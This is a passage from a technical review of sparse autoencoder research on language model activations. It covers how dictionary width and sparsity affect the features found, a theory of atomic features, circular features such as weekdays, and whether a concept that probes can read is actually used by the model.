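To test whether real latents are such compositions, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations. This meta-SAE has 2,304 latents (meta-latents) and uses about four of them to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E, among others. As a check, they gave GPT-4o mini the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 SAE of similar width.

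Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in wide SAEs are often combinations of latents in narrow SAEs. However, their meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. For a latent that represents Einstein, the unexplained part could include components specific to him, which a combination of general concepts would not have. A latent that has absorbed a more general concept would also be decomposable.

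### Probing results at different widths

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs by checking whether they contain latents for concepts that a good dictionary should find. Leask and colleagues ran a similar test on their GPT-2 SAEs, using eight datasets with labels such as a text's language or an Amazon review's sentiment. They trained a probe on the single best latent at each width and described the relation between width and accuracy as "complex and dataset dependent". They repeated the test with the top 50 latents and claimed no trend there either.

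They also deleted the latents most relevant to one concept and measured whether this harmed only that concept's probe or others too. Scores on this test tended to fall as width grew, though not with every increase. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that width mattered little for probes that used only a few latents, and Chanin and colleagues had found more absorption in wider SAEs.

In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 to 524,288 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They measured accuracy with SAEBench's single-latent probes, averaged over 113 tasks. Accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points over the 32-fold increase in width for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The widest Matryoshka SAE reached 77.4%.

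If most of these concepts had only lacked their own latent, the gain should have been larger. The average may combine improvements on narrow concepts with losses on broad ones that split. The wide SAEs may also have had too little data. Vafaii and colleagues trained on only 50 million tokens, so a concept that occurs once per million tokens would appear about 50 times. But a Gemma Scope SAE as wide as their widest, trained on 8 billion tokens, also reached only 77.4%, so more data alone did not solve the problem.

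Vafaii and colleagues point to slow learning as another cause. With plain gradient descent, the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often the latent fires. A latent that fires one-thousandth as often as another therefore takes about 1,000 times as long to correct the same error. They suggest, based on theory, that Adam, the optimiser used to train most SAEs, reduces this difference but does not remove it.

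Their own method, BeFOND, rescales the updates to compensate for rarity. It also replaces the encoder with repeated inference steps, in which overlapping latents suppress one another. Its single-latent accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.9% over the same range of widths. On synthetic data with one latent available for each of 16,384 concepts, it also detected the rarest quarter of the concepts better than the other methods did. The gains from width thus depend partly on the training method, but even BeFOND gained less than two points, and the comparison on Gemma does not show how much of the improvement comes from the updates and how much from the inference.

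### The theory of atomic features

None of these results says what a wide SAE ought to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derive predictions from a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. They are the same three researchers who distinguished linear representation from linear accessibility. Their postulate is that linear representation, $x=Az$, holds exactly for a fixed list of $M$ concepts, which they call atoms. The columns of $A$ have length 1, the strengths in $z$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are non-zero on any input. The postulate also requires that

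$$\lVert Av\rVert\ \ge\ \gamma\,\lVert v\rVert$$

for some constant $\gamma>0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. The difference between two codes with $K$ active atoms has at most $2K$ non-zero entries, so two different codes can never produce the same activation. Some decoder can therefore recover the strengths, but the postulate does not promise that a linear one can.

From this, Peng and colleagues prove that the atoms are unique in a certain sense, provided that the strengths vary freely enough. Any other dictionary that meets the same conditions and reproduces every activation exactly needs at least $K$ active latents. If it has fewer than $M$ latents in total, it needs at least $2K$ active latents on some inputs.

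The nine latents for coloured shapes need only one active latent where the six need two, but they can reconstruct the activations exactly only if "blue" and "square" always have strengths in the same ratio. If blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5, a "blue square" latent that reconstructs both at 0.75 leaves a squared error of 0.125, while separate latents leave no error. The theorem's condition on the strengths excludes the case in which combined latents add no reconstruction error. Whether real activations meet that condition is an empirical question.

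### The recovery principle

A real SAE is almost certainly smaller than the list of atoms, so Peng and colleagues ask what a dictionary of $m<M$ latents learns. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the total of these shares for all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. Their recovery principle guarantees that a good dictionary recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i\ \ge\ C\,T(m)$$

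where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some dictionary direction has a high cosine with the atom's vector and that some latent, with a suitable cut-off, detects the atom with a high F1. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms without giving up the common ones.

The tail total $T(m)$ matters because a dictionary could keep only the $m$ most common atoms. It would then make errors only on inputs that contain one of the others, so its average error would be at most proportional to $T(m)$. Any dictionary close to the optimum must do about as well. Representing atom $i$ badly would add an average error proportional to $p_i$, so a near-optimal dictionary can't do this when $p_i$ is large compared with $T(m)$.

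The proof must also show that the dictionary represents the atom with one latent rather than a mixture. Suppose two atoms are active at a time. Activations for French contracts then fill part of the plane spanned by "French" and "contract", and reconstructing them accurately requires two latents that span nearly the same plane. French recipes likewise require two latents for a different plane. The two planes meet only along the French direction, so the two pairs must share a latent that points in that direction.

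The guarantee covers few atoms. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is about $1/m$ in the same units. Even with $C=1$, the guarantee would then cover only the $\sqrt m$ most common atoms, or 64 at a width of 4,096 and 362 at 131,072. The constant in the proof is larger than 1, so the guarantee covers fewer still. In simulations with up to 4,096 known atoms, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

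The principle also assumes that the SAE allows exactly $K$ active latents and that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. The inaccurate dictionaries in the synthetic experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that training does not always achieve such a low loss.

### Why a broad latent might disappear and return

The recovery principle requires that, in any pair of atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other. It therefore doesn't cover hierarchies, where a specific concept never occurs without the general one. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families of one general concept (the parent) and two specific ones (its children). Under this version, a large enough SAE should have a latent for the parent and one for each child.

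To explain why a medium-sized SAE might lack the parent, they give an example in which "pet" is the parent of "cat" and "dog", every text is about a cat or a dog, and all active atoms have strength 1.

| Latents for the family | Best directions | Does one latent fire on all pets? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "pet" with some "cat" and "dog" | yes | 0.5 |
| 2 | "pet + cat" and "pet + dog" | no | 0 |
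| 3 | "pet", "cat" and "dog" | yes | 0 |

The latent for pets disappears when the family gets a second latent and can return with a third. This is called mesoscale feature splitting, and the mixed directions are called molecules. As the table shows, though, the third latent does not improve the reconstruction, and it makes two latents fire on each text instead of one. Learning it helps only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately and the SAE allows enough active latents. Splitting can therefore result from a shortage of latents or from a tight limit on how many may fire.

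### Do latents persist in wider SAEs?

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 and 4,096 entries respectively. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from question-answering and search datasets, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072 latents. They used 32 active latents for widths up to 4,096, 64 for the next three widths, and 128 for the two largest.

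The theory predicts that many directions in a small SAE reappear in every larger one. In the table, a direction is persistent if it has a one-to-one match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each larger SAE. The last column gives the share of directions that had a match when the same Gemini SAE was retrained from a different random start.

| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Persistent with 128 active latents, Gemini / Nemotron | Matched in a second run, Gemini |
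|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% / 41.0% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% / 63.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% / 41.5% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the directions at width 4,096 persist in all five larger SAEs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wider SAEs simply replace broad latents with narrow ones. Fewer directions persist at width 32,768, but only 54.5% reappear in another training run at the same width, so differences between runs could account for most of the directions that disappear.

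The result depends on sparsity. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest (128), persistence fell in five of six cases. They think this supports the common practice of allowing more active latents in wider SAEs. The theorem does not explain this dependence, because it uses the same $K$ at every width.

A match at a cosine of 0.7 is also weak evidence that a direction is an atom. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a "blue square" latent in one SAE could count as a match for "blue" in another. Peng and colleagues also compared the latents' values across all texts and required a correlation of at least 0.7. By this measure, 59.7% of Gemini latents and 66.4% of Nemotron latents at width 4,096 persisted.

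As the recovery principle predicts, common latents persisted more often than rare ones. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a latent's frequency predicted its persistence with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92. However, the same pattern would appear if rare latents were learned slowly, whether or not the common latents are atoms.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different datasets share the atoms common to those datasets. At width 16,384, between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across five training sets. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the median match was 1% and the maximum 15%. Similar variance in the datasets therefore does not fully explain the overlap between SAEs.

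### Broad and narrow concepts together

To test hierarchies, Peng and colleagues used three sets of labels:

- the first letter and first two letters of common English words
- the continent and country of cities
- the classification of species, from kingdom to genus

For each label and width, the researchers chose the latent and cut-off with the highest F1 on half of the data and scored them on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 was highest at width 65,536 or 131,072. The largest SAEs also recovered both the parent and the child concept in more pairs. On these labels, the gain on narrow concepts did not come with a loss on broad ones.

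Readability here also depended on the input. No SAE of any width reliably detected a city's continent from the city's name alone, so Peng and colleagues embedded the question of which continent the city is in. A wider SAE also has more latents to choose from, so these scores need to be compared with those of random dictionaries of the same widths.

The concept "starts with a" in the Gemini SAEs is one of the clearest cases of a broad latent disappearing and returning. The table groups words by their first two letters and shows the share of each group that the best latent for "a" detects.

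| SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 512, 32 active | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| Width 2,048, 32 active | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| Width 131,072, 128 active | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, other latents detect most words that begin with "ab", "ap" and "as". Their directions contain part of the "a" direction, much as the latent for "short" contained the direction for words starting with S. At width 131,072, the letter and the letter pairs have separate latents.

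The dip vanished when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs 128 active latents. The limit had stayed at 32 as width grew from 512 to 2,048, so a larger dictionary can lose a broad latent when few latents can be active at once. The latent returned in an SAE that was both wider and less sparse, so its return does not show that width alone restores broad latents. Peng and colleagues suggest that feature splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. Relaxing that limit might therefore be enough to get a latent for the letter, without training an SAE 64 times as wide.

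Sparsity also confounds the main results on hierarchies, because the two widths with the highest average F1 were the only ones with 128 active latents. Peng and colleagues repeated that test with 128 active latents at five widths, which is a fairer comparison. They have not tested the theory on the residual stream of a language model, where most SAE research is done. There, SAEs process a separate activation for each token, and the small gains Vafaii and colleagues measured with ordinary SAEs provide little evidence that both broad and narrow concepts become much easier to read.

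### Does any width give the right units?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They argue that SAEs do not find such a set at any width, because small SAEs miss information and large ones contain units that break down into smaller ones. In their view, SAEs of different widths offer different levels of detail, and researchers should try several and choose what suits the task. They leave open the possibility that canonical units exist, and acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

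Peng and colleagues accept that existing SAEs contain composed latents, but they attribute this to the SAEs having too few latents or too tight a limit on how many can fire. On this view, the clusters of related latents that Templeton and colleagues found, such as those for landmarks around the Golden Gate Bridge, are composed latents that share a component for the region. If so, such latents should stop resembling one another once an SAE has enough capacity. In the Gemini SAEs, the median cosine between directions for words starting with "a" or with "a" and a particular second letter fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. The number of active latents also doubled between these two SAEs, so the change in sparsity may again explain the fall.

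The GPT-2 experiments cannot distinguish between the two views. Leask and colleagues increased the width 128-fold while L0 stayed between 35 and 44, and Peng and colleagues would expect compositions under that condition. Repeating the meta-SAE analysis on equally wide SAEs with a higher L0 would test the disagreement directly.

Decomposing latents also fails to show which dictionary is more fundamental, because the latents of narrow SAEs can be mixtures of those in wide ones, and vice versa. Peng and colleagues used the latents of their widest Gemini SAE to decompose a latent from the SAE with 4,096 latents. This latent fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. A combination of 17 directions from the wide SAE matched its direction with a cosine of 0.975, far closer than 17 directions chosen from a random dictionary would get. A good decomposition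 like this shows only that the two dictionaries are related.

Even at a single width, training does not produce a unique SAE. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) repeatedly trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. For TopK SAEs, the matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but of all the latents that fired in either of two SAEs on the same input, only 40% fired in both. They also prove that two SAEs can share the same dictionary and reconstruct equally well while assigning different codes to the same inputs. Because a probe takes the code as input, a concept may not stay readable from the same latent even when the directions persist.

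Part of this instability comes from the design of the SAE. When Nelson and colleagues let latents take negative values, the overlap rose to 63%. They consider agreement between training runs necessary for claims about a network's true mechanisms, because two SAEs that identify different mechanisms cannot both be right. But agreement would not be sufficient, because a training objective that rewards compositions could produce the same ones in every run.

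## Concepts that are not single directions

A single direction with varying strength works well for a concept such as French, which a text can have to a greater or lesser degree. It works less well for the days of the week, because Tuesday is not a stronger form of Monday and the sequence restarts after Sunday. A circle preserves this order but needs two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to find such circles in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B.

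### Weekdays on a circle

Engels and colleagues expected an SAE to cover a circle with many dictionary directions, each pointing to a different part. Two directions could describe the same points, but both would have to fire nearly every time, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They grouped the dictionary directions by cosine similarity, because neighbouring directions on a circle have high cosine similarity, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and plotted the principal components. For one group from layer 7 of GPT-2, the seven days of the week lay in order around a circle. Other groups gave circles for the months and for the years of the 20th century. The radius varied with how strongly the group fired, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

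A group of related directions need not form a single two-dimensional concept. Latitude and longitude, for example, could be two separate one-dimensional concepts. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are statistically independent or never active together. Real activations rarely meet such a definition exactly, so they use two graded scores:

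$$S=\min I(a;b),\qquad M_\varepsilon=\max_{v,c}\Pr\!\left(\lvert v\cdot f+c\rvert<\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\right)$$

$S$ is the mutual information that remains between the two parts after the best rotation. $M_\varepsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band around a line. A high $S$ and a low $M_\varepsilon$ suggest an irreducible feature. The weekday group had an $S$ of 0.95 bits and an $M_\varepsilon$ of 0.48 (with $\varepsilon=0.1$), and ranked ninth of 1,000 groups on the combined score.

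If the days of the week were seven exact points on a circle, they would fail the strict definition, because a line through any two of them would split off a lower-dimensional part. So it matters whether the model also uses the space between those points. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday, which suggests that the model represents time continuously.

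To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on the circle, then moved that point to another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they moved the point to positions on and off the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

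The plane found with the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted to the prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the score difference between the old and new answers to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted plane. At layer 6, the SAE plane still reached −2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had no effect. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so a clear circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

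### Two meanings of "linear"

Whether the weekday circle contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on the meaning of "linear". If a day has the angle $\theta$, its contribution to the activation is

$$\cos\theta\;g_1+\sin\theta\;g_2$$

with two fixed, perpendicular vectors $g_1$ and $g_2$. This is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and two linear probes can read $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ exactly. The representation is linear in the sense that it lies in a linear subspace. It is not linear in the sense of giving each concept a single direction and a strength, because "day of the week" needs both coordinates.

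Engels and colleagues reject only the claim that every concept is one-dimensional. They still treat activations as sparse sums, but let each term of the sum be a point in a small subspace. After discussing an earlier version of the paper with other researchers, they added a note explaining that the title refers to the one-dimensional sense of "linear".

### Every set of days becomes readable

If the seven days of the week are spaced equally around a circle, a line can separate any single day, or any run of consecutive days, from the rest. No line can separate Monday and Thursday from the other five, because the segment joining them has Tuesday and Wednesday on one side and Friday, Saturday and Sunday on the other.

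Suppose an SAE has one latent per day, pointing at that day. Neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, so a JumpReLU threshold of 0.7 makes each latent fire on its own day only. A linear probe can then detect any set of days by giving their latents a positive weight.

| Sets of days | Number of sets | Readable from the plane | Readable from one latent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single days | 7 | 7 | 7 |
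| Pairs | 21 | 7 | 21 |
| Triples | 35 | 7 | 35 |
| All sets, including none and all seven | 128 | 44 | 128 |

The 44 sets agree with Cover's count for seven points in a plane. They also show the order of the days, since the seven readable pairs are exactly the neighbours. In the code, all 21 pairs are readable, so they no longer show which days are neighbours. The codes for Monday and Tuesday are as far apart as those for Monday and Thursday. The days could be rearranged around the circle in any order, and retraining the SAE could still give the same codes.

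The dictionary directions preserve the order of the days, with Monday having a cosine of 0.62 with Tuesday and −0.90 with Thursday. The code can also preserve it if the latents overlap. With a threshold of 0.5, each latent also fires at 0.62 on the two neighbouring days, so the latents for adjacent days fire together. But no single latent shows which days are adjacent. The Monday latent's value does not even separate early Monday from late Monday, because it is the same at equal distances on either side of the latent's direction.

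All this concerns what can be read from the plane. The full activation in Mistral 7B has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe on it could probably separate any set of days from the others. Such a probe might detect "Monday or Thursday" from small differences outside the plane, so its success would not be evidence against the days lying on a circle.

### Each SAE design assumes a shape

The threshold of 0.7 isolates single days because each day sticks out from the rest. For other arrangements, a single latent may not be able to match the concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) compares SAE designs by the region of activation space in which a latent can fire. For ReLU and JumpReLU, that region is one side of a hyperplane, so these designs assume that concepts are linearly separable. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents, so each latent's region is made of pyramid-like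 pieces, which suits concepts that differ in angle. Because k is fixed, TopK also assumes that every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

They tested the first assumption on clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. Only the clusters far from the origin were linearly separable from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for a separable cluster, but stayed at or below about 0.5 for an inseparable one, however many latents were allowed to fire. TopK latents scored about equally on both kinds of cluster, but not very well on either.

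In another test, five clusters each occupied between 6 and 126 of 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when they had more active latents than the cluster had dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could adapt by activating more latents on the larger clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE without either restriction. SpaDE gives each latent a prototype $W_i$, a point in activation space, and computes the code from the squared distances to all prototypes:

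$$f(x)=\text{Sparsemax}\left(-\lambda\,\lVert x-W_i\rVert^2\right)_{i=1,\dots,M}$$

Sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative values that sum to 1 and sets the lowest ones to zero. The number of active latents can vary, and each latent's region can be a bounded patch around its prototype. With a prototype at each of the four points in the earlier language example and $\lambda=5$, each text has a value of 1 on its own latent and 0 on the others, so SpaDE isolates even the weak Catalan text.

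SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster, and on four of ten image classes in activations from the image model DINOv2. But these tests covered only concepts that exclude one another. In a language model, many other concepts contribute to the same activation, so two French texts may lie far from each other and from any single prototype. Hindupur and colleagues do not present SpaDE as the best design in general, and they warn that its latents can become too specialised.

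### Combining latents to fit a region

ReLU latents can together isolate a region that none of them isolates alone. For example, suppose one latent fires from Monday to Thursday and another fires from Thursday to Monday. Each covers more than half of the week, but they fire together only on Monday and Thursday. In general, a group of ReLU latents can isolate a concept on a given dataset if no other point lies inside the concept's convex hull. This condition is weaker than the one described earlier for a single latent, and any set of days on a circle satisfies it.

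Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of latents in a revised version of their paper. For a synthetic concept surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.41, and requiring seven latents to fire together raised the F1 to 0.89. They also tested ten image classes and sentences from Yelp reviews with one to five stars. They used a linear classifier's error to judge which of these real concepts were geometrically easy or hard, so the results do not directly show whether the convex hulls overlap.

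A linear classifier separated the tench, a fish, better than any other image class. One ReLU latent detected it with an F1 of 0.45, and five together reached 0.77. Since the tench was so easy to separate, the single latent probably did poorly because the SAE had not learned a suitable direction, rather than because of the tench's position among the other classes. A concept that needs several latents may therefore still be simple.

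Requiring more latents to fire together eventually misses too many of the concept's examples. If five latents each fire independently on 80% of the examples, all five fire on only 33%. A linear probe avoids this by using a weighted sum of the latents, which can be high even when some of them don't fire. Competition between latents, as in a TopK autoencoder, can also substitute for combining them. For 12 of the 15 real concepts, the best result across both designs came from a single TopK latent.

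A latent's region can also be close to a concept without matching it. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and, for each letter, took the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70% of tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents approximately matched their letter. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and such latents often fired on tokens with the letter in second place. A rule describing the latent for B scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so testing on held-out tokens had missed most of the mismatch.

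### The cost of covering a subspace

The number of latents an SAE needs for a concept that fills a plane or a larger subspace depends on how many may fire together. If only one latent may fire, it can reproduce only points along its own direction. For days of the week on a circle, seven equally spaced directions, one per day, leave an error of up to 43% of the radius, at points halfway between two days. Reducing the maximum error to 10% takes 32 directions, and reducing it to 1% takes 315. If two latents may fire together, three directions 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point in the plane exactly.

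Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Suppose that a concept fills part of a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions, and that at most $k<d$ latents may fire for it. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the number of directions must be at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a six-dimensional concept, halving the error multiplies this bound by 32 if one latent may fire, by 4 if two may fire, and by 2 if three may fire. Once six may fire, six directions are enough, if latents can take negative values.

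Even with enough active latents, an L1 penalty favours extra directions. A unit vector at 45 degrees between two perpendicular directions needs a strength of 0.71 on each, for a total of 1.41. A third direction along that vector needs a strength of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any in-between direction lowers the loss, even though the original directions already span the subspace. The proof assumes that each input gets its optimal code, and it does not cover TopK SAEs.

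A similar effect did appear in TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data. For 16-dimensional concepts, about 32 latents accounted for 90% of the relevant contributions when 64 could fire on an input. When only 32 could fire, the number rose to about 650. For four-dimensional concepts, the number stayed near 8. So a tight sparsity limit can split a concept into many latents even if the concept contains no narrower ones. This differs from the splitting described earlier, where broad concepts split into narrower ones as the dictionary widens.

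### How SAEs cover curves in practice

Mathematicians call smooth curves and surfaces manifolds. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold that needs a two-dimensional plane. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

- In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace and serves as coordinates for every point.
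- In shattering, different latents fire on different parts of the manifold, as with one latent per day.
- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping parts, and no small group describes the whole.

An ideal sparse decoder provably achieves compact capture if it reconstructs well, some $k$ dictionary directions span the manifold's $k$-dimensional subspace, and all cosines between dictionary directions are below $1/(2k-1)$. For a plane, that limit is 1/3, so a dictionary with one direction per weekday fails the condition. In experiments on synthetic circles, spheres and other shapes, TopK SAEs came closest to compact capture with about four active latents. SAEs with fewer active latents shattered the manifolds, and those with many more diluted them.

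Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They chose latents one at a time to reconstruct manifolds for concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week. Adding latents kept improving the reconstructions well past the number of dimensions that each manifold occupies, which indicates dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years with the same final digit, while others carried information about the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of the work took place, gives temperature as another example. One latent fires on cold weather, at one end of the curve, and another fires on extreme heat, at the other end.

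Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could also explain why repeated training runs produce different latents. On a continuous circle, rotating all the dictionary directions by the same angle gives an equally good set of latents. Two SAEs could therefore have no latents in common and still describe the same circle. This weakens the argument that differences between runs mean one of the SAEs is wrong.

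It is also harder to find the latents that belong to one manifold than the weekday result suggests. Latents that serve as coordinates can have perpendicular directions, and latents at opposite ends of a curve can point in very different directions, so grouping by cosine may miss them. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted a model of which latents fire together and which exclude each other:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

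$s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ fires and −1 otherwise, $h_i$ accounts for how often it fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between latents $i$ and $j$. Latents that serve as joint coordinates have positive links, while latents that each represent one day have strongly negative ones. In a comparison on three known manifolds, with only three latents per manifold, grouping latents by these links or by simple co-firing rates gave the correct groups, but grouping by cosine similarity did not. Without labels, the method recovered temperature and colour, and also found a group for degrees of uncertainty in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

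### What probe accuracy misses

Seven probes, one for each day of the week, would score 100% whether the days lie on a circle in the right order, lie on a circle in the wrong order, or each have their own latent. Their accuracy shows that the days can be distinguished but doesn't show how they are arranged.

A better test is whether a probe can place a day it was not fitted on. Suppose we fit a linear map to the positions of Monday to Saturday on the circle and then apply it to Sunday. The map places Sunday correctly if its inputs are coordinates in the plane, but fails if its inputs are one latent per day. The Sunday latent never fired in training, so a weight penalty keeps its weight at zero, and the map outputs only its offset, a point close to the centre and slightly on the side opposite Sunday.

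Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether the latents that detect a family of concepts, such as weekdays or months, also show which member is present. They used SASA, an SAE design that replaces single latents with groups of six dictionary directions and keeps the 20 groups with the largest values. Sparsity applies to whole groups, so the latents within one can act as coordinates. On GPT-2 Small, they selected the one group, or up to six ordinary latents, that best detected each family, then trained a linear classifier on these to predict the member. Across ten families, the classifier was right 86.2% of the time with SASA and 68.9% with the best ordinary SAE.

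The comparison measures how compactly an SAE stores the family, not whether its whole code contains the information. If an SAE has one latent per month, a probe on six of them can identify six months but can't tell the other six apart, which gives 58% accuracy if all months are equally common. A probe on all twelve would make no mistakes. The selection rule also favours latents that fire on every month over those that tell months apart. SASA's representation was more compact, but it preserved the model's predictions slightly less well than the other SAEs, and language models' descriptions of its groups predicted their activity less accurately.

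## From readable to used by the model

When a probe predicts French from an SAE's latents, it is tempting to conclude that the language model uses the concept of French. The conclusion rests on a chain of four statements:

1. A linear rule predicts the label "French" from the latents on held-out texts.
2. The activation therefore carries information about whether a text is in French.
3. The network therefore represents whether a text is in French.
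4. The network therefore uses this representation to produce its output.

Held-out accuracy supports the first statement directly. Each "therefore" needs evidence of its own.

### From a label to information

A label can coincide with something simpler than the concept, as with the latent that detected machine-written text by its full stops. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how well simple clues can predict a label. For each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, it used 500 concepts and texts that a language model wrote to express them. The test set included texts that use a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that respond to the word alone. Linear probes on the activations reached an average AUC of 0.940, and a logistic regression on word counts, without any activations, reached 0.914. A probe could therefore do nearly as well on these texts by detecting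 characteristic words. The first statement would still be true, but the other three would be about those words rather than the concept.

The second statement follows from the first, and one can even put a number on it. Let $Z$ be the label and $H(Z)$ its entropy, the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation. As Harding explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), a probe's expected log loss sets a lower limit on the mutual information $I(Z;x)$, the amount by which the activation reduces that uncertainty:

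$$I(Z;x)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid x)\ \ge\ H(Z)-\text{log loss}$$

If half of the texts are French, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits per text shows that its input carries at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a text is French. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so a lower bound from a probe on the code also holds for the activation.

This step is sound but establishes little, because activations preserve nearly everything about the input. They therefore carry information about almost any property the text determines, whether or not a later layer uses it.

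### What counts as representing a concept

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a philosophical tradition that explains representation through information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing meant carrying information in this sense, no network could misrepresent a Spanish text as French. Mutual information allows for errors, but it is symmetric, so the language of a text carries as much information about the activation as the activation carries about the language. Yet the language does not represent the activation.

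Harding draws on the philosophy of cognitive science for three criteria, and proposes a test for each:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. A successful probe is enough to show this.
- **Use.** The network uses this information to perform its task. The test is an edit that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain but hardly affects probes for other properties. If the output gets worse, the network used the information.
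- **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly. The test is an edit that moves the probes towards the true label. If the output improves, the activation misrepresented the property.

A probe is plausible here if the later layers could decode the property in a similar way. Harding illustrates the third test with BERT, an early language model from Google. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. An edit that moves the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

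Under these criteria, an activation represents something only if the network uses it, so the third statement in the chain already includes the fourth. A probe alone cannot establish either statement.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) objects that Harding ties each representation to one task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, and tying the map to a single trip loses most of that explanation. Yetman also rejects Harding's misrepresentation criterion, which Harding includes because errors in a representation should explain a system's failures. Someone with an accurate map will get lost every time if they consistently misalign it with the compass, and a driver who stays on the highways will manage with a map that is wrong about everything else. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes criteria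 specifically for beliefs, considers a misrepresentation criterion redundant for its purposes.

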